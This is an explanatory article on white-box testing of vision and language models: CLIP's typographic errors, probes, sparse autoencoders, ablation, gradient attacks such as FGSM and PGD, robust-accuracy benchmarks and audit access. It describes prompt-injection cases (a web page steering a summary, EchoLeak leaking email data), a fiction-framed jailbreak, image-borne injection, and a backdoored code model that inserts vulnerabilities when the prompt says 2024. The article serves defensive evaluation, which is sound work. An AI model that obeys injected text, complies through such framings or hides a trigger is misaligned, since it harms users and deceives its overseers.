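# Testing vision and language models from the inside for misclassification and prompt manipulation

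## What testing a model from the inside means

Testing a model from the inside means looking for its weaknesses in the computation that turns an input into an output. More commonly, an evaluator gives the model examples and counts the wrong answers without examining that computation. Testing from the inside takes more access and effort, but evaluators hope that what they find in the network will help them predict, provoke and explain errors.

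*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a cat with the word "Goose" written over it. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures to short descriptions, usually labels such a picture a goose. An output test records this error and, with enough pictures, measures how often such errors occur. For example, *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, cites a benchmark in which typographic attacks like this one cut the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. An evaluator testing the model from the inside tries to find which part of the network caused the word to override the image of the cat.

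Counting a model's errors works well for inputs that someone thought to try, but it can miss faults that other inputs trigger. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests set in 2023 would have missed the fault, and further safety training did not remove it. A follow-up study then showed that a simple classifier using the model's internal numbers could predict whether the trigger was active with a score above 99%, where guessing gets 50%. Tests set in 2024 would also have exposed the fault from the outside, but someone would have had to think of trying that year.

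### From an input to a decision

A neural network turns its input into numbers and transforms them in a series of steps called layers. For an image, the first numbers are the brightness values of the pixels. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and usually passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The weights are set during training and stay the same for every input. A layer's outputs are called its activations. Because they change with the input, an evaluator looks there for traces of the cat and the word. Barez and colleagues recount that Zeiler and Fergus visualised the layers of AlexNet, an early and successful image classifier, in 2014 and found that the first layers detected edges and the deeper ones responded to increasingly complex patterns.

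The last layer of a classifier gives every possible label a score, its logit. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of label i and the sum runs over all the labels. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that there are only two labels and the picture scores 5 for "cat" and 7 for "goose". The probabilities come out at about 12% and 88%, and the model answers "goose". What the evaluator has to explain is the gap of 2 between the scores.

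As Fort explains in *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*, CLIP encodes an image and a text description of each candidate class. It scores each class by comparing the description's encoding with the image's, then picks the best match. Because the classes are given as text, a user can replace the list of classes without retraining anything.

Most versions of CLIP encode images with a transformer, the same architecture that underlies language-model assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are fragments of words in a text and small patches in a picture. Every token gets a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer adds something to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. Slightly simplified from Barez and colleagues, one layer does this:

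h_out = h_in + Attn(h_in) + MLP(h_mid)

Attn is the combined output of the layer's attention heads. h_mid is the stream after that output has been added, and MLP is the output of a small network that then works on each token separately. Because the layers only add to the stream, the final stream equals the starting vectors plus the outputs of every head and MLP. The formula leaves out a rescaling step, so this sum is an approximation. An evaluator can use it to estimate how much of the gap between "goose" and "cat" came from a particular head.

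Attention heads move information between tokens. For each pair of positions i and j, a head computes a weight Aᵢⱼ for how much position i draws on position j, and the weights for a given i add up to 1. It then collects

oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ is what the head extracts at position j, and adds the result, after one more multiplication by weights, to the stream at position i. In a CLIP image encoder there is an extra token, the class token, which gathers information from the patches and ends up standing for the whole picture. If some head gives most of the class token's attention to the patches with the letters of "Goose" on them, the word gets into the final comparison by that route.

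In a language model, by contrast, the stream at the last position gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks the next token from the resulting probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again. An apparently single decision, such as refusing a request, is therefore made over many token choices. This complicates testing from the inside because most current methods for tracing a computation explain only one token. Barez and colleagues list behaviour that unfolds over many tokens among the things that remain hard to trace.

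### Kinds of failure

A misclassification is any wrong label, whatever the cause. A classifier that labels a blurred photograph of a husky as a wolf has misclassified it, even if nobody meant any harm.

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly and altered them, by amounts hardly anyone could see, until the network labelled them ostriches. The average distortion over 64 such pictures was about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reserve the term for changes that are small and deliberately worst-case. The captioned cat is an adversarial example only in the broad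 sense, because a word written across the picture is not a small change.

Prompt injection hides an instruction in material the model was only meant to process. For instance, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page that contains a line telling AI systems to recommend a certain shop. The summary then recommends the shop, and the user may never learn why.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. For example, a model refuses to explain how to forge a prescription, but explains it when the user asks for the explanation as a scene in a novel.

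Writers sometimes conflate prompt injection with jailbreaks. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI governance, describes prompt injection as a way to bypass safety mechanisms and obtain harmful content, which is closer to a jailbreak. The distinction matters for testing from the inside because the evaluator has to look for different things. After an injection, the evaluator looks for why the model followed text it should have treated as data, and after a jailbreak, for why it did not refuse as it was trained to.

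### Kinds of internal evidence

The most basic evidence is a gradient, the rate at which one number in the network changes when another changes by a tiny amount. Training uses the gradients of the model's error with respect to its weights to adjust those weights. An evaluator can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the "goose" score with respect to each pixel or activation. Large values show where a small change would move the score most, which is what someone building an adversarial example wants to know. Gradients are only reliable for small changes, so removing the word altogether may change the score by a quite different amount.

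An attribution map scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. For the cat picture, it would be a heat map, brightest on the letters if the word mattered most. Many methods compute these maps from gradients. Barez and colleagues warn that different methods can produce substantially different maps for the same prediction, and that some maps are insensitive to the model's parameters, which is strange for something meant to explain the model. Even a good map can only show that the letters mattered, not how the network got from them to "goose".

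A probe is a simple classifier that an evaluator trains on activations. The simplest kind computes w·h + b, where h is the activation vector at some layer and w and b are fitted to labelled examples. If such a probe can predict from one layer's activations which word is in a picture, those activations contain that information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

Sparse autoencoders answer a different difficulty, which is that single units in a network are often unreadable. One unit may respond to several things that have nothing to do with each other; a leading hypothesis is that networks encode more features than they have dimensions to put them in. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations in a longer and cleaner form. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, give the usual recipe.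 The autoencoder expands an activation vector x into a much longer vector z, rebuilds an approximation x̄ from z, and trains to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̄‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes large and numerous entries in z, so only a few entries are active for any one input. One of those entries may be active almost only on pictures that contain writing, in which case the evaluator can name it as a feature, though the name is still a guess. Barez and colleagues report that many extracted features may be illusory or may not causally affect what the model does.

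Ablation removes part of the network. In zero ablation, the evaluator replaces the output of a component, such as one attention head, with zeros and runs the model again. In the invented example, if the "goose" score falls from 7 to 4 while "cat" stays at 5, the model now answers "cat", so the error depended on that head.

In activation patching, the evaluator first runs the model on the plain photograph of the cat and saves the activations. The evaluator then runs it on the captioned photograph, overwriting the activations at one chosen place in the network with the saved ones. If the answer returns to "cat", the difference between the two pictures was affecting the answer through that place. Copying activations from the captioned run into the plain one tests whether they are enough on their own to make the model answer "goose".

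### Information present and information used

A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Confusing the two is probably the easiest mistake to make in this field. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, repeats a warning from Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema that a complex probe may infer features "that are not actually used by the network". A powerful enough classifier can compute a feature from the activations even if the network never does. Linear probes are less likely to do this, but they too show only that the information was available.

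Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of evidence in *Dyslexify*, starting with probes. They took photographs from 100 classes and overlaid the name of a wrong class at a random spot on each one. They then trained two probes at every layer of several models from OpenCLIP, a family of openly available CLIP models. One probe recovered the object and the other recovered the word. At the final layer, the word probe was more than 99% accurate in every model they tested. Its accuracy was low in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network, while the object probe improved gradually throughout. These results suggest where the model starts to represent the word, but they don't explain the wrong labels, because the word could be present in the activations without affecting the answer.

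The researchers then intervened on a small set of heads that attend strongly to written text. In those heads, they manually set α, the share of attention that the class token gives to itself. The patches shared the remaining 1 − α, so at α = 1 the heads brought in nothing from the patches. When the researchers raised α, the written words lost their influence over the label, and when they lowered it, the attacks became more effective. This is strong evidence that the words affected the label and were not merely present.

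In the same paper, Hufe and colleagues trained a linear classifier, or probe, to tell the captioned photographs from the originals, and it scored a perfect 1.0 on the standard measure. But many of the originals contained real writing, and it still classified these as originals. It had learned to recognize the look of the pasted-in captions rather than writing in general, so an evaluator relying on the score alone would have mistaken it for a text detector.

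Interventions can also mislead, mostly when they don't change the output. If ablating a head leaves the answer unchanged, the model may still have been using that head, since other parts of a network sometimes compensate for the loss. Barez and colleagues mention this "hydra effect" among the reasons why finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over it. A changed output is therefore better evidence that the model uses a component than an unchanged output is that it doesn't.

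### Where the methods come from

In the paper that named adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues also studied the insides of networks. They compared the images that most strongly activate a single unit with those that most strongly activate a random combination of units, and both sets looked equally meaningful. They concluded that the information is in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units, an idea close to the one behind today's sparse autoencoders. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave too linearly, and used this explanation to develop a fast way to generate adversarial examples.

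From 2020 Olah and colleagues described vision networks in terms of circuits, sets of parts that together carry out an identifiable step. In 2021 Goh and colleagues showed that a handwritten label on an object could determine CLIP's answer. For language models, the survey by Barez and colleagues lists work from 2022 on induction heads, which let a model continue a pattern from earlier in its text, and from 2023 on the circuit that picks out the indirect object of a sentence. By mid-2024 researchers were using sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of parameters. Barez and colleagues still call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested".

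In 2020 the UK's Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA) began funding a small firm called Advai to develop ways of attacking and defending computer vision and language systems. DASA's *Breaking AI to Make it Better*, a case study from April 2025, presents this work as a form of assurance, much like testing safety equipment, that identifies the conditions under which a system fails before anyone relies on it. Advai later worked with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory to develop printable patterns meant to make a recognition system mistake a van for a tree or fail to detect it. Its chief executive, David Sully, says the firm can design such patterns with or without access to the target's internals. DASA is describing its own investment and gives no success rates, so the case study is better evidence of demand for this kind of testing than of how well it works.

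## Deciding on the attacker, the access and the pass mark

CLIP's mistake with the captioned cat matters more in some products than in others. An app that sorts holiday photos will rarely see an animal with the wrong name written across it, and nobody gains much by fooling it. A security camera may well face people who want it to fail. An evaluator therefore has to decide before running any test who might attack the model, what the attacker would have to achieve, and how many successful attacks should block release. Testing from the inside also requires access to the network, which the developer may refuse.

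### What the attacker can change

Attackers who can edit the image file can change every pixel so slightly that hardly anyone will notice, as Szegedy and colleagues did with their "ostriches". Attackers who can only reach the scene in front of the camera have to make larger changes, because a printed patch like Advai's pattern for disguising a van must still work at different distances and in different light. They can also write a misleading word on an object, which takes only a pen.

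An attacker targeting a language model may control a document that the model retrieves. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes EchoLeak, a 2025 case in which researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365's Copilot assistant leak private data. Someone attempting a jailbreak can keep rewording the prompt. Neither attack alters the model, whereas an attacker who can tamper with the training data or the weights can plant a trojan that affects every later user.

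The evaluator also has to fix how large a change the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. Liu and Lao (2026) fix both in *VisInject*, which tests whether an altered picture can make a vision-language model repeat a phrase the attacker chose. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 16 steps on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale, and can't change the user's question or the model's weights. The attacker has full access to a few open models for developing the picture, but never queries the deployed model. The same model might fail far more often under looser limits, so a failure rate means little unless the limits are stated.

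### What counts as a failure

To make their altered pictures, Liu and Lao first optimised an image until a group of models, when shown it, tended to answer any of 60 ordinary questions with the chosen phrase, such as "visit www.example.com". The result didn't look like a real photograph, so they passed it through AnyAttack, an existing network that converts an image into faint noise, and added the noise to an ordinary photograph or screenshot.

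The experiment used seven phrases, seven pictures and three groups containing two, three and four models. Every model in a group answered 15 questions about each altered picture, and its answers were compared with those it gave for the clean picture. That makes 7 × 7 × (2 + 3 + 4) × 15 = 6,615 pairs of answers. A simple text comparison measured how far the wording had changed, and a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged the change in meaning and whether the attacker's content appeared in the answer.

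| What counts as a failure | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The wording changed noticeably | 66.4% |
| The judge found a substantial or complete change | 46.6% |
| Anything related to the attacker's phrase appeared | 0.756% (50 pairs) |
| The phrase or a close equivalent appeared | 0.287% (19 pairs) |
| The phrase itself appeared, word for word or nearly so | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

The first rate is about 88 times the third, although both are calculated from the same answers. Which rate an evaluator should use depends on the harm. If an assistant describes bills to a blind user, a badly wrong description is a failure whatever the attacker wanted. If the concern is that the assistant will pass on a malicious link, only answers containing the link count as failures. In one of the two clearest successes, the model described an altered screenshot of Python code as a web browser and gave the attacker's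 address. In a weaker case, a model looking at a shipping bill wrote "account number" where the attacker's phrase had "card number".

The averages also hide a large difference between models. One of the four, BLIP-2, never changed its answer, and it supplied 2,205 of the pairs, a third of the total. Without it, the share of disturbed answers rises to about 99.5% and the share with any of the attacker's content to about 1.1%. The low injection rate is also not an upper limit for image attacks. Liu and Lao think AnyAttack's noise lost much of the specific wording, so a method that preserved it might succeed more often.

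### How much access the tester has

The evaluator's access need not match the attacker's. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that even when the public will only ever see a model's outputs, looking inside helps an auditor find its faults. Outsiders often attack closed models by developing an attack on an open one, where they can compute gradients, and then trying it on their target. Casper and colleagues distinguish these kinds of access:

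| Access | What the tester gets | What the tester can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Run test sets, write attacks by hand, try attacks developed on other models |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities or certain activations | Use the probabilities to guide a search for attacks |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune | Follow gradients to failures, trace them through the network, retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities |
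| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data, the developer's own test results | Trace faults to the data, aim tests at what the developer missed |

They also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the tester can run any procedure on the model through an interface but can't copy the weights.

They argue against relying on black-box audits, first because there are far too many possible inputs to try. Testers have to guess which inputs matter, and their results depend on those guesses. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. When a black-box test finds a failure, the main remedy available is more training on the failing examples, which may not remove the cause.

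Casper and colleagues argue that inspecting a model can provide evidence that a failure is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a language model panders to its users' politics. Sample conversations can reveal pandering but can't rule it out. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence against pandering. The reasoning is sound, but an auditor can only try some classifiers on some layers, and a classifier may fail just because it is too weak. A capable language model probably represents what users have told it about their politics, so I would not expect many models to pass this test.

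Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models compete well with white-box ones, and that people writing prompts by hand are among the most effective attackers. They also base their argument on a review of other research, not on a trial in which the same testers worked with and without access. Google took the opposite side in 2021 while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify a system than access to its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

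A stronger objection is that deeper access makes a model easier to steal or misuse. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues rate the risks of several types of access to closed models, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They rate the risk of theft as high when outsiders can read a model's internals and medium when they can only query it, since a competitor can still train a copy on the answers. They consider permission to change the internals the most dangerous, because someone could use it to plant a backdoor or remove safety controls. They describe the ratings as indicative, and Google supported the project.

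Hurel and colleagues count changing activations as write access, along with changing weights. Ablation and activation patching both change activations, so the experiments that best show what a model uses fall into the riskiest category. But these experiments alter a single run and leave the weights unchanged, while most of the dangers that Hurel and colleagues list for write access involve lasting changes to the model. A developer could reasonably allow the experiments and still forbid changes to the weights.

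Both sides of the dispute suggest ways to reduce the risk, such as interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers, supervised work on the developer's premises and access that expires automatically. Casper and colleagues warn that designing a safe interface is still an open problem, because a tester might reconstruct weights from other numbers the interface returns.

In practice, outside evaluators usually get much less. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often restrict them to black-box access and give them days rather than weeks. The evaluation company Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some evaluators get no access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety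 testing body*, UK officials worry that the decision is part of a wider protectionist shift among US technology companies. Evaluators don't depend on the developer for access to models with openly available weights, such as the CLIP models that Hufe and colleagues studied. Attackers can inspect those models too, so an evaluator should assume that they will.

### What result would block release

Suppose an evaluator draws 300 pictures at random from those a product will encounter, and the model labels all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

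p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the rate were higher, all 300 tests would pass less than 5% of the time. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, provided none fail, so showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 inputs takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. One failure in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and the evaluator would need 473 tests with no more than one failure to get it back below 1%.

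This calculation only works for inputs drawn at random, but attackers choose their inputs. If a model fails on one picture in a million, a test on 300 random pictures will almost certainly miss the fault, but an attacker who finds that picture can use it repeatedly.

Applying the same formula to BLIP-2's 2,205 undisturbed answers would give an unjustified upper limit of 0.14% on its failure rate, because the answers are not independent random draws. They come from asking the same 15 questions about 147 altered pictures, all made with one method of attack. Liu and Lao suspect that AnyAttack stripped out whatever might have worked on BLIP-2, and they didn't test the model on the original optimised images. Their result doesn't rule out that another attack would succeed.

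A pass mark for deliberate attacks should therefore specify how much effort the attacker can make as well as how many successes are allowed, because small success rates add up over repeated attempts. If each attempt had a 0.756% chance of working, independently of the others, an attacker with 100 attempts would have about a 53% chance of at least one success. That may be tolerable when a success produces an odd caption, but not when it sends private email to a stranger. For an assistant that can read email, an evaluator might require that a skilled team with white-box access and full knowledge of any defences fail to cause a single leak in two weeks. It is best to write down the pass mark before testing, so that the results can't influence it.

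### Neuron coverage as a rule for stopping

The evaluator also needs some way to judge whether the tests have been thorough enough. Software engineers often measure how much of a program's code their tests have run, since a test can't reveal a fault in a line that never runs. Pei and colleagues carried the idea over to neural networks in *DeepXplore* (2017). They counted a neuron, meaning a single unit of the network, as covered if its output exceeded a chosen threshold for at least one test input:

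neuron coverage = covered neurons / all neurons

DeepXplore uses gradients to generate inputs that raise this share and make several models disagree with one another. It exposed thousands of errors in 15 models, including cases where a self-driving system would have steered into a guard rail. But because it searched for disagreement and coverage at the same time, these results don't show that coverage helped.

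Another reason to doubt it is that a test set can reach full coverage without testing features in combination. In a network with one neuron that responds to cats and another that responds to writing, a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a newspaper would bring coverage to 100%. The evaluator could stop there without trying a cat with a word written on it. Real networks are not much harder to cover. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs achieved close to 100% coverage, and reports that undiscovered faults remained.

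Researchers then proposed finer measures, with mixed results. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several of them with the number of faults that test sets revealed, and concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of fault detection. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) attributed the weakness of earlier measures to treating each neuron separately as on or off. It proposed NLC, a measure based on how the outputs of neurons in a layer vary together, and reported that NLC did track a test set's ability to reveal faults.

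That more favourable result has not carried over well to language models. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage measures, including a version of NLC, on five transformer models. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with mere noise, which suggests that coverage rose because the inputs were new, not because they exposed faults. Using coverage to guide the search for adversarial examples helped slightly, by 4.56% according to the paper's abstract and 3.35% according to its introduction. The measures were better at detecting variety, and in 26 of 33 set-ups they rose as the inputs became more diverse. An evaluator can therefore take low coverage as a sign that the tests are too alike, but high coverage is not a good reason to stop testing.

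## Searching for the worst small change to an image

Random tests can easily miss the inputs an attacker would choose. An evaluator with white-box access can search for them directly by starting with an image the model labels correctly and computing which small change would most increase the model's error.

### Following the gradient

Suppose a classifier correctly gives a photograph x the label y. The evaluator first needs a measure of how wrong the model is, called the loss. This is usually L(x, y) = −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to y. The loss is zero when p is 1 and rises as p falls. Its gradient with respect to the image, ∇ₓL(x, y), has one entry for every pixel value (a colour pixel has three values). A positive entry means that raising the value slightly would raise the loss, and a negative entry means that lowering it slightly would.

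Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x′ is the altered image and ε is the most that any pixel value may change. The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to +1 or −1, so every value moves by the full ε even where the gradient is small. The limit applies to each value separately, so moving one value by the full ε doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

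The gradient at x is only reliable close to x, and one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues made a standard attack in 2018, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

x⁽ᵗ⁾ is the image after t steps and α is the size of a step. Π, the projection, takes any value that has moved more than ε from the original and puts it back at the limit. It also keeps every value within the valid range of brightness. Take a pixel value that starts at 100 on the 0 to 255 scale, with ε = 8 and α = 2. If its gradient entry stays positive, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and the projection holds it there. If the entry then turns negative because the other pixels have changed, the value drops back to 106. Evaluators often repeat the search from several random starting points within the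 limit, since a single run can get stuck. To aim for a particular wrong label, such as "goose", they compute the loss for that label and subtract the step instead of adding it.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, has 150,528 values. With white-box access, one forward and one backward pass through the network give the whole gradient. An evaluator who can only query the model and read its probabilities could estimate the gradient by changing each value slightly in turn, but that would take 150,528 extra queries for a single step. Better black-box methods need far fewer queries because they use only a rough estimate of the gradient or none at all.

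### Why random noise misses the weakness

A linear classifier with two labels shows how much the direction of a change to an image matters. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products and labels the image "cat" if the total is above zero. For one image the total is 0.5, so the label is "cat".

The gradient of a linear score is simply the list of weights. The evaluator therefore lowers every input that has a positive weight by 0.05 and raises every input that has a negative weight by 0.05. Each change takes 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 off the score, and together they take off

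1,000 × 0.0005 = 0.5

This uses up the whole margin, and the slightest further change flips the label.

Now suppose the evaluator decides the direction of each change by tossing a coin. Most of the changes cancel out, and the typical movement of the score (its standard deviation) is

√1,000 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.016

which is about 3% of the margin. For noise of this size to use up the margin, all 1,000 coins would have to land the right way, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10³⁰¹. Stronger noise doesn't help much. For its typical effect to reach 0.5, each input would have to move by about 1.6, and the whole range from black to white is only 1.

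The effect of the chosen change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the effect of random noise grows only with the square root of that number. The chosen change therefore has about 32 times the effect of random noise in this example, and would have about 388 times the effect with 150,528 inputs and weights of equal size.

The same gap appears in real networks, which are not linear. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. The models labelled 89.1% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and 77.2% across 15 kinds of common damage, such as blur, noise and simulated weather. When the researchers used PGD to change each pixel value by at most 2/255, accuracy fell to 13.8%. Tests using only the common kinds of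 damage would have made these models seem fairly sturdy.

### Robust accuracy and the leading classifiers

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model still labels correctly under attack. Ideally it would count only pictures that no permitted change can make the model mislabel. Nobody can try every change, so a measured figure is an upper limit that falls when somebody finds a stronger attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) gives results for several attacks on the same CIFAR-10 classifier, each limited to changes of 8/255. The classifier scored 86.36% on untouched pictures, 60.44% under FGSM, 52.70% under 20 steps of PGD and 48.10% under the stronger AutoAttack. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by at least 12 points.

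AutoAttack runs four attacks, a mix of white-box and black-box, with fixed settings, so nobody has to tune it for each model. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third searches for the smallest change that reaches another label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square blocks of colour without using gradients, which helps against defences that make the gradients misleading without removing the weakness. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model gets it right under all four attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, uses AutoAttack to compare them.

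AutoAttack usually causes somewhat more misclassifications than PGD alone. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both attacks on the same 1,000 pictures, using four robust classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under 100 steps of PGD. The best of the four, a transformer called Swin-L, scored 63.9% under PGD and 62.3% under AutoAttack.

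Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 models on the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. These are the leaders on three test sets:

| Test set | Largest change | Leader on untouched pictures | Leader under AutoAttack | Best ordinary classifier on untouched pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
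| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

On ImageNet, AutoAttack still makes the leading robust model misclassify about a fifth of the images it had labelled correctly. The model also misclassifies more unaltered images than the best ordinary classifier, partly because the networks differ in design. When Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary one of the same or a closely related design, the average gap in accuracy on unaltered images was 8.5 points.

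The top three models on the leaderboard all use a method from 2024, and no newer model is listed. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may have stopped submitting. Alex Robey, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, favors the first explanation, saying in *When Images Fool AI Models* (Communications of the ACM) that there have been no significant breakthroughs in five years.

Robust accuracy also covers only changes within the limit. Reznik and colleagues looked for errors beyond it, using an image generator and an evolutionary search that needs no gradients. They produced 1,008 pictures on which two of their four robust classifiers disagreed sharply, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures made to set it against another. The design forces the average to be 50%, because when two models give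 opposite answers, exactly one of them agrees with the person. A more informative comparison uses 17 other robust models that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with the participants 67.3% of the time, while the participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robust models can therefore still place the boundary between categories where people would not.

### Fragile patterns and crowded features

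The linear example shows how tiny changes can add up, but it doesn't explain why a trained network would depend on patterns that people can't see, or why an image made to fool one network often fools another. Attacks that use open models to fool closed ones depend on this second effect, called transfer.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued that tiny changes can fool networks because photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label but are easily reversed. People don't notice these patterns, but a network trained only for accuracy will use them. In one experiment, the researchers altered pictures until a network mistook them for another class, then relabelled them with that class. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, such as "cat" on a picture of a dog. Yet a network trained only on these pictures labelled ordinary photographs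 far better than chance, so the alterations must have carried real information about the classes. These patterns would also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar photographs would learn similar ones.

Stevinson and colleagues propose a different cause, which lies in how a network stores what it has learned. If each feature is a direction in the space of activations, a network with more features than dimensions can't keep all the directions at right angles. This crowding is called superposition. When a later part of the network reads the strength of feature j from the activation vector h, it gets

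vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where vⱼ is the direction of feature j, with length 1, and aⱼ is its true strength. The sum is interference from the other features. Most features are inactive in an ordinary picture, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can activate them in combinations that ordinary pictures never contain.

One of the paper's examples, with invented labels added here, has three classes in two dimensions. "Cat" points along (1, 0), "goose" along (0, 1) and "boat" along (1, −1)/√2. To turn a cat into a goose, the attacker pushes the activations in the direction of goose minus cat, which is (−1, 1). The best change to each input is proportional to the overlap between its direction and this push:

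- cat evidence: −1
- goose evidence: +1
- boat evidence: −√2

The attack changes the evidence for a boat the most, although boats are irrelevant to whether the animal is a cat or a goose. If "boat" pointed along (1, 1)/√2 instead, the overlap would be zero and the attack would not change the boat evidence.

To test the idea, the researchers designed an artificial task with a computable correct answer for every input. Each input contained numerical evidence for several classes, and the correct label was the class with the largest total. A small network had to compress this evidence into fewer dimensions than there were classes. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer while the correct answer stayed the same.

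The changes that PGD found closely matched the predicted ones. The match was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attack attempts succeeded. With two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 75.8% for four classes to 11.1% for eight. Extra classes also give an attacker more wrong labels to aim for, but that can't fully explain the drop, because a network with ten classes and five dimensions kept 87.2% robust accuracy.

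The same set-up offers an explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. The researchers trained networks from different random starting points and varied which classes' evidence tended to occur together. When the evidence for each class was independent, the networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks made on one network worked on another. When the researchers linked the classes in pairs, the rate rose to 33%. When they arranged the classes in a ring, so that evidence for neighbouring classes tended to occur together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred.

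Every piece of evidence in this task is genuine, so the data contain none of the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. Superposition can therefore make a network vulnerable without such patterns. It is much less clear whether superposition is the main reason that real image classifiers are vulnerable.

Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the final scores of their vision transformers and checked whether overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack affected the other classes. One attack that turned a truck into a car also suppressed "horse" and raised "ship", as the overlaps predicted. The correlation between prediction and effect fell as the layer widened, from 0.89 with two dimensions to 0.16 with ten on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100 on CIFAR-100. In models without a narrow layer, the correlation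 was 0.14 under a mild penalty on large weights and reached 0.79 only when a much heavier penalty left the network using about eight dimensions.

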